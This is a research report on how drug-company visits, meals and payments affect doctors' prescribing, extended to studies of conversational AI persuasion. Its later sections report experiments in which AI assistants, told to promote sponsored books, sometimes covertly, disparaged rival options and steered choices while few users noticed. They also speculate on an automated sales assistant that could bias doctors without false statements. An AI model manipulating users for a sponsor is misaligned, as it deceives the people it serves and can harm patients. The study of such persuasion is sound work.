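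Most of the results were evidence against the learning model. In the final appendix, experienced doctors and over-prescribers responded more strongly for all eight drugs. When doctors scored one standard deviation higher on the study's measure of over-prescribing, the response in the drug's share of prescribing was 1.1 to 8.2 percentage points larger, depending on the drug.

The effect of a visit usually grew as a drug became familiar. For Anoro, an inhaler for chronic lung disease, a visit raised the drug's share by 0.42 percentage points in its launch year and by 4.18 points five years later. Most of the other drugs showed a similar rise. The effect also grew for drugs whose official labels had not changed, which suggests that the rise did not come only from representatives having new research to discuss.

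One result does fit the learning model. For seven of the eight drugs, a visit made doctors who had never prescribed the drug to a Medicare patient 13 to 31 percentage points more likely to do so. Some of these doctors may have learned from the representative that the drug existed. But the model also predicts that they would respond more than doctors who had already prescribed the drug, and they increased its share of their prescribing by less.

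To account for the possibility that experienced doctors have more patients who need the drug, Marquardt and Ryan measured each drug's share among close substitutes instead of among all patients with the disease. They found similar patterns in doctors' responses. They also considered whether doctors might treat repeated visits as a signal, reasoning that a company would not keep coming back unless its drug was worth hearing about. That would give companies a reason to concentrate on doctors who prescribed too little, but companies mostly did not do this.

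A harder problem is that the study measures responses in percentage points. Suppose a visit raises an inexperienced doctor's prescribing from 1% to 1.5% and an experienced doctor's from 20% to 22%. The experienced doctor shows the larger response in percentage points, even though the inexperienced doctor's prescribing rose by half and the experienced doctor's by a tenth. Some of the evidence against learning could come from this choice of measure.

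Marquardt and Ryan prefer a simpler account in which visits don't change doctors' beliefs and work entirely through θ, which is high for some doctors and low for others. This account fits the data, including the repeat visits to the same doctors, but θ covers everything from gratitude to habit, so the fit doesn't show which is responsible. Their conclusion also softened. In the 2024 version, they report "strong evidence to the contrary" on learning as a primary mechanism. In the published abstract, they say they found limited support for learning as the dominant mechanism but could not rule it out.

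Other studies have found signs that sales visits inform doctors. *Informational Shocks, Off-Label Prescribing and the Effects of Physician Detailing* (Shapiro, 2018) examined antipsychotics, whose makers US authorities had pursued heavily for off-label promotion, meaning promotion for uses the Food and Drug Administration has not approved. Drug companies had paid more than $12 billion since 2004 to settle 31 federal cases over such promotion. Shapiro compared each doctor's prescribing over time and used two scientific studies that revealed new information about the drugs. According to Marquardt and Ryan, he found evidence that visits probably helped inform doctors about favorable side-effect profiles.

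That finding is hard to explain by goodwill alone, but it is consistent with steering. A representative has strong reason to pass on good news about a drug and little reason to volunteer bad news, so a doctor could learn something true at every visit and still end up with too favorable a view of the drug.

Huang, Shum and Tan (2018), in *Is pharmaceutical detailing informative?*, found that sales visits reduced prescriptions of the cholesterol drug Crestor for older and Asian patients, for whom they describe it as contraindicated. A representative who only wanted more sales would not discourage its use in anyone. By contrast, Agha and Zeltzer's 2022 study of blood thinners, which Marquardt and Ryan also summarize, found that visits increased prescriptions both for patients who should have had the drug and for those who should not.

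The evidence suggests that sales visits can inform doctors when there is something new to tell them, such as a recent trial or a safety warning. But companies also make many repeat visits, and the need to inform doctors does not explain well a fourth or fifth visit about a drug the doctor already uses.

### Trials of academic detailing

Drug companies have not published trials in which they visited a randomly chosen half of their doctors. Researchers have run randomized trials of academic detailing, in which the visitor has nothing to sell. These trials provide much cleaner evidence that a conversation can change what doctors prescribe.

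*Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach* (Avorn and Soumerai, 1983) describes a randomized trial of 435 doctors, identified through Medicaid records, who prescribed three groups of drugs that the researchers considered overused, including the painkiller propoxyphene. Some doctors received visits from clinical pharmacists along with mailed "unadvertisements", some received only printed material, and the rest received nothing. The doctors who were visited cut their prescribing of the target drugs by 14% compared with those who received nothing. Printed material alone produced no such change.

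The contrast with the mailing suggests that the personal visit caused most of the effect. It also suggests that a visit can work without commercial gifts, though gifts may add to its effect.

Later trials found broadly similar results. The Cochrane review *Educational outreach visits* (O'Brien et al., 2007) covered 69 studies with more than 15,000 health professionals. In the directly comparable studies, visits raised compliance with the recommended practice by a median of 5.6 percentage points. For prescribing, the median was 4.8 points, and the middle half of results fell between 3.0 and 6.5. A typical program would raise compliance from, say, 50% of doctors' decisions to about 55%. Many programs combined the visit with other measures, such as reminders, so the visit may not account for the whole effect.

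These figures do not transfer directly to sales visits. Doctors have less reason to distrust an independent educator, and the educator usually has better evidence. A sales representative may have to overcome more suspicion but can return every few weeks for years, which few public programs can afford. Mizik and Jacobson mention that Pennsylvania sent its own visitors to counter the drug companies' message and later stopped. The state concluded that the visits had some effect but not a lasting one, and that they took a great deal of labor and money.

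## Meals and small payments

Sales visits, unlike academic detailing, usually come with food. Open Payments records the date of each meal and the drug it promoted, but it doesn't record visits without food. Much of the recent research on drug promotion is therefore about meals.

### What one cheap meal goes with

DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, studied 279,669 doctors who prescribed drugs in four classes. They compared doctors who had received a single meal promoting the most-prescribed brand in each class with doctors who had received none. The meals cost less than $20 on average. They adjusted for specialty, practice setting and how much each doctor prescribed.

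| Promoted drug | Average share of its class | Odds ratio, one meal against none | Share that the odds ratio implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The last column applies each odds ratio to the drug's average share, so it is only a rough guide. Fortune's *A Cheap Lunch From a Pharma Rep Can Influence Doctors' Prescriptions* (2016) reported the desvenlafaxine result as "118% more likely". That is a fair reading of the odds ratio because the drug is rarely used, but it amounts to about seven more prescriptions per thousand. Rosuvastatin has the smallest odds ratio in the table, but its gain is about twice as large as desvenlafaxine's.

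The industry's trade group, PhRMA, disputed the implication that companies were manipulating doctors. The study could not settle the matter because its meal records ran from August to December 2013, while its prescription data covered the whole year, so many of the prescriptions came before the meal. A doctor who prescribed a lot of rosuvastatin in the spring and accepted a lunch promoting rosuvastatin in October would have strengthened the association. DeJong and colleagues warned that they had not shown cause and effect.

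Other researchers have found the same association many times. The review discussed earlier, Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues' *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (2021), covered 36 studies containing 101 analyses, 89 of which found that payments were associated with more prescribing. Thirty studies found this in every analysis they ran, and the other six found it in some analyses but not in others. But most of the studies were at serious risk of bias, and more than half did not account for companies' targeting of heavy prescribers, so shared flaws could explain their agreement.

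A study of diabetes drugs suggests how much the flaw can matter. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared 102,590 doctors, matching those who received payments in 2016 with similar doctors who did not. In 2017 the paid doctors averaged 57.8 more insulin claims than the unpaid doctors, but nearly all of that gap already existed in 2016. Since then, the paid doctors' claims had grown by only 2.4 more than the unpaid doctors'. Earlier payments may have caused some of the existing gap, but treating 57.8 as the effect of the 2016 payments could overstate that effect more than twentyfold.

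### Before and after the first payment

In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) avoided this problem by comparing each doctor's prescriptions for a drug with the same doctor's prescriptions for it in earlier months. They linked nearly four million payments related to 574 drugs to Medicare prescriptions from 2013 to 2015. More than 95% of the payments were for food, worth $16 on average.

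Suppose that a doctor's patients spend $200 a month on a drug before the doctor's first lunch and $225 a month afterwards. Over the same months, spending among the patients of doctors who never receive a payment for that drug goes from $150 to $160. The estimated effect is

(225 − 200) − (160 − 150) = $15 a month

The calculation removes the doctor's starting level of prescribing, so the result isn't biased when companies target heavy prescribers. It also removes the effect of anything that changes use of the drug everywhere, such as a television campaign.

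Carey and colleagues ran this comparison for each of the 12 months before and after a doctor's first recorded payment for a drug. Before the payment, spending on the drug followed the same trend among patients of paid and unpaid doctors. Afterwards, it rose gradually among the paid doctors' patients, then returned to its earlier level after about a year. Over that year, spending averaged 7.6% higher, but the number of patients taking the drug averaged only 1.8% higher. Spending rose more than patient numbers because the effect came mainly from expensive drugs.

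In the second half of the year, payments of $20 or less raised spending by $22 a month, almost as much as the $23 increase from payments of all sizes.

The paper's first draft (2020) gave a lower figure, 4%, as the effect of a single payment, and some later work still quotes it. The 7.6% covers the first payment and any that followed within the year, and doctors who received at least one payment received 2.8 on average. For Medicare drugs in general, 7.6% is the figure to use, as long as it is read as the effect of starting a relationship with a company.

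An increase of this size easily pays for the meals. Carey and colleagues estimated that each visit with a meal cost a company $213, and that 2.8 visits cost $596 and brought in $3,051 over the year, a return of about 412%. They called the calculation speculative, and it uses a low estimate of what a representative's time costs.

Parallel trends before the payment can rule out a slow build-up in the doctor's interest, but not a sudden one. For example, a conference talk might lead a doctor both to accept a lunch about a new drug and to start prescribing it in the same month.

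*Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) used the same method on cancer drugs that doctors administer, and found that spending on the drug rose 4.1% in the year after a payment. The increase began in the month of the payment. Most payments were again small; 97% were meals and 90% were below $35.

### Whether patients got better or worse drugs

Payments should push doctors toward weaker drugs if representatives mislead them, and toward better ones if representatives teach them something useful. Carey and colleagues tested this in three drug classes whose clinical trials use a common measure, such as the percentage by which a statin lowers LDL cholesterol. They scored each drug and averaged the scores of the drugs each doctor prescribed. Payments had no detectable effect on this average. The results rule out a fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations, which would be far too small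 to matter clinically. The earlier draft had reported a statistically significant but similarly tiny decline.

The researchers also looked at five drugs that lost patent protection, including Abilify and Celebrex. Doctors who had received payments for the brand moved their patients to the cheaper generic at least as quickly as other doctors did. A doctor who put the company's interests first would have kept patients on the brand.

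The patent test is weaker than it looks. Companies mostly stop promoting a drug before its generic rival appears, so by then few representatives were still asking doctors to prescribe it. Pharmacists can also often substitute the generic themselves. In the draft, paid doctors tended to switch patients to extended-release versions, which were still under patent, cost substantially more and offered little beyond convenience. Their loyalty to the company may have shown up in those switches instead.

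### Hospital rules as an instrument

In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) used a different approach to study about 12,250 cardiologists and two heavily promoted statins, Pfizer's Lipitor and AstraZeneca's Crestor, in 2011 and 2012. Like Marquardt and Ryan, they used the fact that strict rules at academic hospitals also reduce companies' contact with independent doctors nearby, because the area becomes less worthwhile for a sales force. This approach does not depend on the timing of payments.

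Strict rules at someone else's hospital can serve as an instrument, meaning something that changes how many doctors receive meals but affects their prescribing in no other way. Suppose that 70% of independent cardiologists receive meals in a region with lax hospitals and 60% in a region with strict ones. Suppose also that they write an average of 100 branded statin prescriptions in the lax region and 97 in the strict one. The effect of a meal relationship is then

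(100 − 97) / (0.70 − 0.60) = 30 prescriptions

The division is necessary because the rules affected only one doctor in ten, so the whole difference must come from those doctors. In the real data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the strictness of nearby rules lowered a cardiologist's chance of receiving a meal by about 7 percentage points.

Grennan and colleagues extended the method to estimate separate effects for doctors whom companies were likely to approach and those they were likely to ignore. Company meals raised the average cardiologist's prescribing of the promoted statin by about 32%. The increase was 54% for cardiologists whom companies targeted and 8% for those they avoided.

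A ban on meals would have a smaller effect than these figures suggest, cutting use of the two branded statins by 19% and of all statins by 5%. Many cardiologists received meals from both companies, so the companies' efforts partly cancelled out.

These estimates are well below the 73% reported in the project's 2018 draft, and the 32% for the average doctor is less than half that figure. Carey and colleagues cite the draft's number, as do Agha and Zeltzer, but the 2024 paper supersedes it.

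The effect of the meals would not have been visible in the raw data. A promoted statin had an average share of 3.3% among cardiologists who received meals from its maker and 3.6% among those who did not. Companies had targeted cardiologists who would otherwise have prescribed less than average, and the meals raised their prescribing to roughly the level of everyone else. For most Medicare drugs, the selection was in the opposite direction, since doctors who would later receive a payment were already prescribing 9% more.

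Doctors near strict hospitals may prescribe differently for reasons other than company contact, a problem that also affects Marquardt and Ryan's method. To adjust for this, Grennan and colleagues used a model that selected from 129 characteristics of doctors, hospitals and regions. The results held up across many variations, but they depended on adjusting for regional differences.

### Colleagues who received nothing

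Payments can also influence doctors who don't receive them. Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, studied three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, from 2014 to 2016. They counted two doctors as peers if the doctors shared at least 11 Medicare patients in a year, and checked whether a doctor prescribed more of a drug after a peer received money from its maker.

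The study separated food, with a median value of $13, from speaking and consulting fees, with a median above $2,000. Each quarter with a food payment raised the recipient's prescribing by 5%, and each quarter with a fee raised it by 6%. A fee also raised the prescribing of each of the recipient's peers by about 2%.

The effect on each peer is small, but the effects add up. In Agha and Zeltzer's sample, a fee added 0.37 patients per quarter for the doctor who received it and 0.02 for each peer. Doctors who received fees had more than 60 peers on average, so the combined effect on peers was about 1.2 patients per quarter (60 × 0.02), about three times the direct effect. Over three years, payments of all kinds raised prescriptions for the three drugs by 23%, and peers accounted for a quarter of the increase.

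The evidence on peers is in one way more reliable than the evidence on recipients, because companies did not choose the peers. Recipients' prescribing was already rising before their first payment, and Agha and Zeltzer had to assume that this trend would have continued unchanged without the payment. If enthusiasm for a new drug would have made recipients' prescribing rise faster anyway, the estimates of the direct effect are too high.

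### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Drugs | What the estimate covers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues | 574 Medicare drugs | First payment and any others in the next year | 7.6% in spending, 1.8% in patients |
| Carey, Daly and Li | Cancer drugs | First payment after at least a year without one | 4.1% in spending |
| Agha and Zeltzer | Three new blood thinners | Each quarter with a food payment | 5% in patients |
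| Grennan and colleagues | Two branded statins | A whole meal relationship | 32% in prescriptions |

The largest difference is between the effect of a few more lunches and the effect of having any relationship with a company. The before-and-after studies measure what happens when payments begin, and they must exclude doctors who were already receiving payments when the data began. In the cancer study, this removed many of the doctors with the most frequent contact. Among cardiologists who received a meal from a statin company, 73% received another the following year. Grennan and colleagues compared doctors with these continuing relationships to doctors who had none, so their estimate includes any effects that built up over years of visits.

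Agha and Zeltzer's results suggest that the effects of repeated meals could add up to close much of the gap. Doctors who received food payments for a blood thinner received them in an average of four of the 12 quarters. At 0.06 extra patients for each of those quarters, the total is 0.24, or about 22% of the 1.11 patients these doctors averaged, which is much nearer to 32%. But that total is right only if the effect of each lunch lasts, and Carey, Lieber and Miller found that it fades within about a year.

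The drugs studied also differ. Carey and colleagues calculate that Shapiro's study of antipsychotics implies an increase of about 14% in the year after a visit, which falls between the two groups of estimates. Unpaid doctors are also an imperfect comparison, because some saw representatives who brought no food and some heard about the drug from a paid colleague. If these contacts raised their prescribing, the before-and-after studies understate the effect.

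Revisions to the papers changed the estimates nearly as much as differences in method did. The blood thinner study's estimates fell from 10% for small payments and 65% for large ones in an early draft to 5% and 6% in later versions. A fair summary is that starting a meal relationship raises spending on a drug by 4% to 8% over the following year, and that a long relationship can raise prescribing by considerably more. The 32% figure comes from one class of drugs and one specialty, so it is a poor guide to promotion in general.

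### The meal or the visit

These estimates all combine the effect of the food with the effect of the sales pitch, because a representative normally hands over lunch while talking about the drug. Grennan and colleagues treat the meal as a marker of the whole relationship. Separating the two effects would require records of visits without food, or an experiment in which a company brought lunch to a random half of its appointments and gave the same pitch at all of them.

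People often explain the effect of meals by reciprocity, the social rule that someone who accepts a favor should return it. The evidence is largely against the crudest version of this explanation, in which doctors trade prescriptions for gifts and a larger gift buys more. A typical speaking or consulting fee was worth about 150 times as much as a typical meal, yet prescribing increased by 6% with the fee and 5% with the meal. Grennan and colleagues found no meaningful difference between cheap and expensive meals.

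These results don't rule out a subtler form of reciprocity. A sandwich may make a doctor feel as obliged as a steak would, because what matters is having accepted something. Or the doctor may feel no obligation, and the food may simply get the representative 20 minutes of attention they would not otherwise have. Under either explanation, cheap lunches should work, expensive ones should add little, and the effect should wear off.

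Reciprocity cannot easily explain why colleagues prescribed more, since they had received nothing to repay. It also does not explain why academic detailing works without commercial gifts. It fits better with a study described in a review by Fickweiler and colleagues, in which doctors' prescribing of two drugs tripled after the manufacturer paid all their expenses for a symposium at a tourist destination, though the symposium itself may also have influenced them. The same review found that doctors who accepted money to attend symposia or do research were more likely to ask their hospital to stock the company's drug, while those who accepted lunches were not.

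An automated sales representative can't bring lunch, which could make it much less influential if meals work mainly by creating obligation. But it may not need meals if their main effect is to get representatives time with busy doctors, because software can answer questions at any hour.

### Doctors' belief that only others are swayed

Most of the 105 residents in the survey mentioned at the start of the report (Steinman and colleagues, 2001) thought that gifts influenced their colleagues but not them. The survey did not compare these answers with prescriptions, so it cannot show whether the residents underestimated the influence on themselves or overestimated it on others.

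Prescription data suggest that many doctors underestimated how much meals influence them, but also that the mistake is easy to make. Agha and Zeltzer suggest multiplying their patient counts by 5.4 to allow for patients outside their sample. With that adjustment, a quarter in which a doctor receives a food payment adds about 0.3 patients, or one extra patient for every three doctors who accept lunch. No doctor could detect that by looking back over a year's work, especially when the drug was a reasonable choice for the patient. A doctor can therefore honestly deny trading prescriptions for meals and still be wrong that the meals have no effect.

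Larger changes can escape notice as well. The doctors who went to the symposium insisted that it had not affected their prescribing.

Not all doctors deny being influenced. Lieb and Scheurich (2014), in *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry*, surveyed doctors in Germany, and 42% believed that representatives' visits influenced their prescribing. Only 11.5% of the doctors they contacted replied, so the true share could be quite different.

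### The case for meals

Extra prescriptions are not necessarily bad for patients. Grennan and colleagues make the best argument for meals, which begins with price. In 2011 patients paid about $33 a month for a branded statin that cost perhaps $2 to make. With prices so far above cost, some patients who would benefit from statins don't take them.

In the model, meals offset about half of the drop in statin prescribing caused by prices above production cost. Statins would make up 16.3% of the cardiologists' potential prescriptions if patients paid only what the drugs cost to make and companies gave no meals. At actual prices, the share would be 15.0% without meals and was 15.7% with them.

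This remedy is expensive because roughly two-fifths of the extra branded prescriptions went to patients who would otherwise have taken a generic at about a seventh of the price. If doctors were already making the right choices for their patients, meals would leave consumers worse off and companies better off.

The argument therefore holds only if doctors underprescribe statins for some other reason, such as forgetting to test cholesterol or failing to explain the benefits. Grennan and colleagues express this error as the dollar amount by which doctors' choices undervalue a month of treatment. Once insurers' costs are included, consumers gain from meals only if the error exceeds $225. Using clinical trial results and a standard value for added years of life, they estimate it at $368 and conclude that meals probably benefited consumers in this market.

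That conclusion depends on how well the trial patients represent the cardiologists' patients. The trial enrolled British adults over 60 who already had diabetes or diseased arteries. Grennan and colleagues calculate that consumers gain only if more than 61% of the Medicare patients would benefit as much as those in the trial, assuming the rest would not benefit at all. American guidelines do support the general point, since following them fully would have raised statin use by 24%.

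The defense is weaker for other drugs. Agha and Zeltzer found no sign that payments brought the use of blood thinners closer to clinical guidelines. In the cancer study, Carey, Daly and Li found that doctors treated more patients after a payment, and that the added patients were less likely to die to begin with. The share of patients who died within a year should have fallen for that reason alone, but it did not measurably change. The results rule out a drop of more than 0.74 percentage points. Trials of the newer immunotherapies, which accounted for two-thirds of the payments, would imply a drop of about two points.

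Even for statins, the comparison is only between doctors who received meals and doctors who did not. A visitor who wasn't selling a drug could remind cardiologists to test cholesterol and prescribe a generic, which would treat the same neglected patients without anyone paying the brand-name price.

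## What conversational AI does to people's choices

An automated sales representative would have to persuade doctors to prescribe a drug through conversation alone. The closest test of this is an experiment in which AI models helped people choose a book while promoting some titles over others.

### An assistant with something to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 US adults who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while others chatted with an assistant running on one of five leading AI models, three from US companies and two from Chinese ones. Each time the assistant searched the catalog, the search returned the five closest matches, and the software randomly marked one as sponsored. A reader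 unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

This design avoids the selection problem in studies of drug marketing, because sponsored books were no better than the others on average and no company had picked the readers most likely to respond.

The experiment had five versions. On the search page and in the basic chat, sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. In the persuasion chat, the researchers also told the model to steer readers toward the sponsored book. The labelled chat added a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" tag on each promoted title. In the covert chat, the model was told to persuade readers without their noticing.

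| Version | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labelled | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion, covert | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The best comparison is between the plain chat and the persuasion chat, because they differed only in the instruction to persuade. That instruction raised the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 128% and an odds ratio of 4.3. Five years after launch, a sales visit for the inhaler Anoro raised the drug's share of prescribing by about four points. The five AI models did not differ significantly from one another, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

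Few readers noticed that the model was promoting certain books. In the persuasion chat, 22.3% of readers reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books the model had promoted. In the covert chat, 14.6% reported bias. The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

The label lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of one, so the experiment cannot show that labels are useless. The labelled and covert chats ran in February 2026, a few weeks after the other three versions and with different people, but recruitment was the same both times, so this probably matters little.

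### How the models steered readers

Salvi and colleagues coded every book description in the three persuasion chats for eleven tactics. In the unlabelled, open version, models used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones, and linked the book to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. They gave unsponsored books caveats or warnings 55 points more often than sponsored ones, and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. They gave sponsored books demonstrably false praise only 3 points more often.

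Disparaging the other books was more closely associated with readers choosing the sponsored book than praising the sponsored book was. Caveats about the other books had the strongest association, followed by flat descriptions of them and then by links between the sponsored book and the reader's tastes. These are only correlations, because the models decided when to use each tactic. For example, a reader who was already lukewarm about the other books may have prompted more caveats about them.

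An assistant for doctors could use the same tactics without making a false statement, so a doctor who checked every sentence would find no errors. If asked about blood thinners, it could write a paragraph on the sponsor's drug that mentioned the patient's age and kidney function, then only one line on each rival, naming its worst side effect.

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. Descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than the rest in the open version, but only 29 words longer in the covert version. Readers chose sponsored books 20.5 percentage points less often in the covert version, though still about twice as often as chance would predict.

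### Why a free book differs from a prescription

Readers paid nothing for the book, and most did not want it very much. After choosing, they could keep it or take $1 instead, and only 30% to 39% kept it, although books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the cash. Getting someone to choose a different book is a fairly easy test of persuasion when they would trade either book for $1.

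The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between versions. Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the models had created real conviction, but indifference would explain it equally well. When readers learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion chats and by 1.2 points on the search page. The 5-point drop represents roughly one in seven of the people in those chats who had wanted the book.

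Doctors do not pay for the drugs they prescribe either. But a bad prescription can harm a patient, and a doctor may have to justify it to the patient or an insurer. Doctors also know more about the options. A reader looking at five unfamiliar novels depends heavily on the assistant's descriptions, while a doctor choosing a statin has usually prescribed several. Bhatia and Krishnamurthi found that doctors seldom switch patients to another drug once they are taking one.

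The book experiment is therefore most relevant to a patient's first prescription, when several similar drugs would work. Even there, the 34-point result is better read as evidence that large effects are possible than as a forecast. A real sponsor would have some advantages that the experiment left out, because the sponsor could promote its drug to the doctors most likely to want it and return to them for years.

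### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The book experiment tested one broad instruction to persuade, whereas *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of making a model more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Persuasive conversations moved opinion an average of 9.4 points further than the control condition did.

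| Change to the model or its instructions | Added persuasion, in points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Training to select persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Training to select persuasive replies, open models | 2.32 |
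| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

A point here is one step on a scale of agreement, not one more person in a hundred changing their choice, so these figures can't be compared with the book results or with shares of prescriptions.

Personalization added the least, about a twentieth of the average effect. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions trained them on nine other facts, such as age and political party. No method of personalization added more than one point in any experiment.

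Training helped more, at least for open models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model. A drug company would therefore not need the most advanced AI to build a persuasive representative.

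Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, against fewer than 10 with other instructions. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise.

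Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

This style of persuasion would suit medicine. Representatives already bring journal reprints to sceptical doctors, and a model can produce far more evidence in a few minutes than a person can. Doctors should be better than the general public at spotting a false claim about a drug, but only if they check the sources. Most of the OpenEvidence users NBC interviewed did not routinely check them.

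A chat with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Visits to doctors similarly outperformed printed material in Avorn and Soumerai's trial of academic detailing. In the one experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later.

### Whether it helps to know the person

Other experiments have found more benefit from personalization. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's personality or political views influenced them significantly more than untailored ones, including on how much they would pay or donate. In a debate experiment cited in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 with demographic information about its opponent out-persuaded human debaters in about two-thirds of trials. But GPT-4 might have beaten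 the humans without that information, so the comparison does not show how much the information added.

Political experiments by Lin and colleagues show how easy it is to overrate personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that every participant in the first three experiments received tailored answers, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment included a group that received untailored answers, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the group that received tailored ones.

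None of the 2026 studies repeats Hackenburg and colleagues' design, but their results give little reason to expect a large gain from personalization. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in only one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A company with an outdated profile of a doctor might therefore do better to send a generic message.

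Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring could backfire even when the information was right. They told 407 participants about a fictional city's flood barrier and showed them a risk budget that experts had recommended. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. In some versions, it explained its points through the participant's job, studies or hobby. This made it less persuasive than the plain assistant, as did a warm tone with praise and emojis. Combining the two was no more persuasive than the plain assistant. The assistant announced that it was using the participant's background, so subtler tailoring might have worked better.

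In every version, including the plain assistant, most participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. Participants knew nothing about the project beforehand, and the assistant ended its answers by encouraging them to reconsider, so some may simply have followed its suggestion. Still, the result suggests that an AI model can turn people against expert advice without having any information about them.

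Repeated contact with an AI may matter more than a detailed profile of the user. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. The repeated conversations had a larger effect on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed than whether it remembered earlier chats or had a profile of the user. Nobody was selling anything, so the study is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

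*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), from November, still describes the evidence as divided between studies that found a benefit and large ones that found little added value over strong generic prompts. A file of background facts probably adds a small amount to a conversation that is already persuasive. This only partly answers whether a message written for one doctor beats a good message written for a hundred similar ones, because none of these experiments used anything like a doctor's prescribing record, which may be more useful to a seller than age or hobbies.

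A model can also adapt to what someone tells it during the conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models given no profile of the participant could still respond to what the participant typed, and the book assistants used tastes that readers had just described. A doctor who asks for advice usually describes the patient and the decision, which may be all the information a sponsor's model needs.

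### When clinicians receive wrong advice

Trials on experts have mostly studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Researchers give clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice and measure how it changes their decisions. The errors do not benefit a sponsor, but the trials show how readily bad advice affects experts' judgment.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran an early trial of this kind, before such trials used chatbots. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. They were right about 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which might for example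 rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The rate at which their first-choice diagnosis was correct was 18.3 percentage points lower.

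The researchers changed the advice in 50% of cases, and 18.3 more diagnoses in every 100 were wrong, which gives a rough pass-through rate of 37% (18.3 divided by 50). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the rate among those who did may have been closer to half. With 44 doctors and six cases, neither figure is precise. The comparison group had good AI advice, so the trial cannot show how doctors would have done without any.

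*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used a task closer to prescribing. In two online experiments, 223 people who said they were doctors each treated 60 imaginary patients for a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and participants learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

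| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, and without it | 70%, 20% | 70%, 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for each group, out of 100 | 69.5 and 51.0 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
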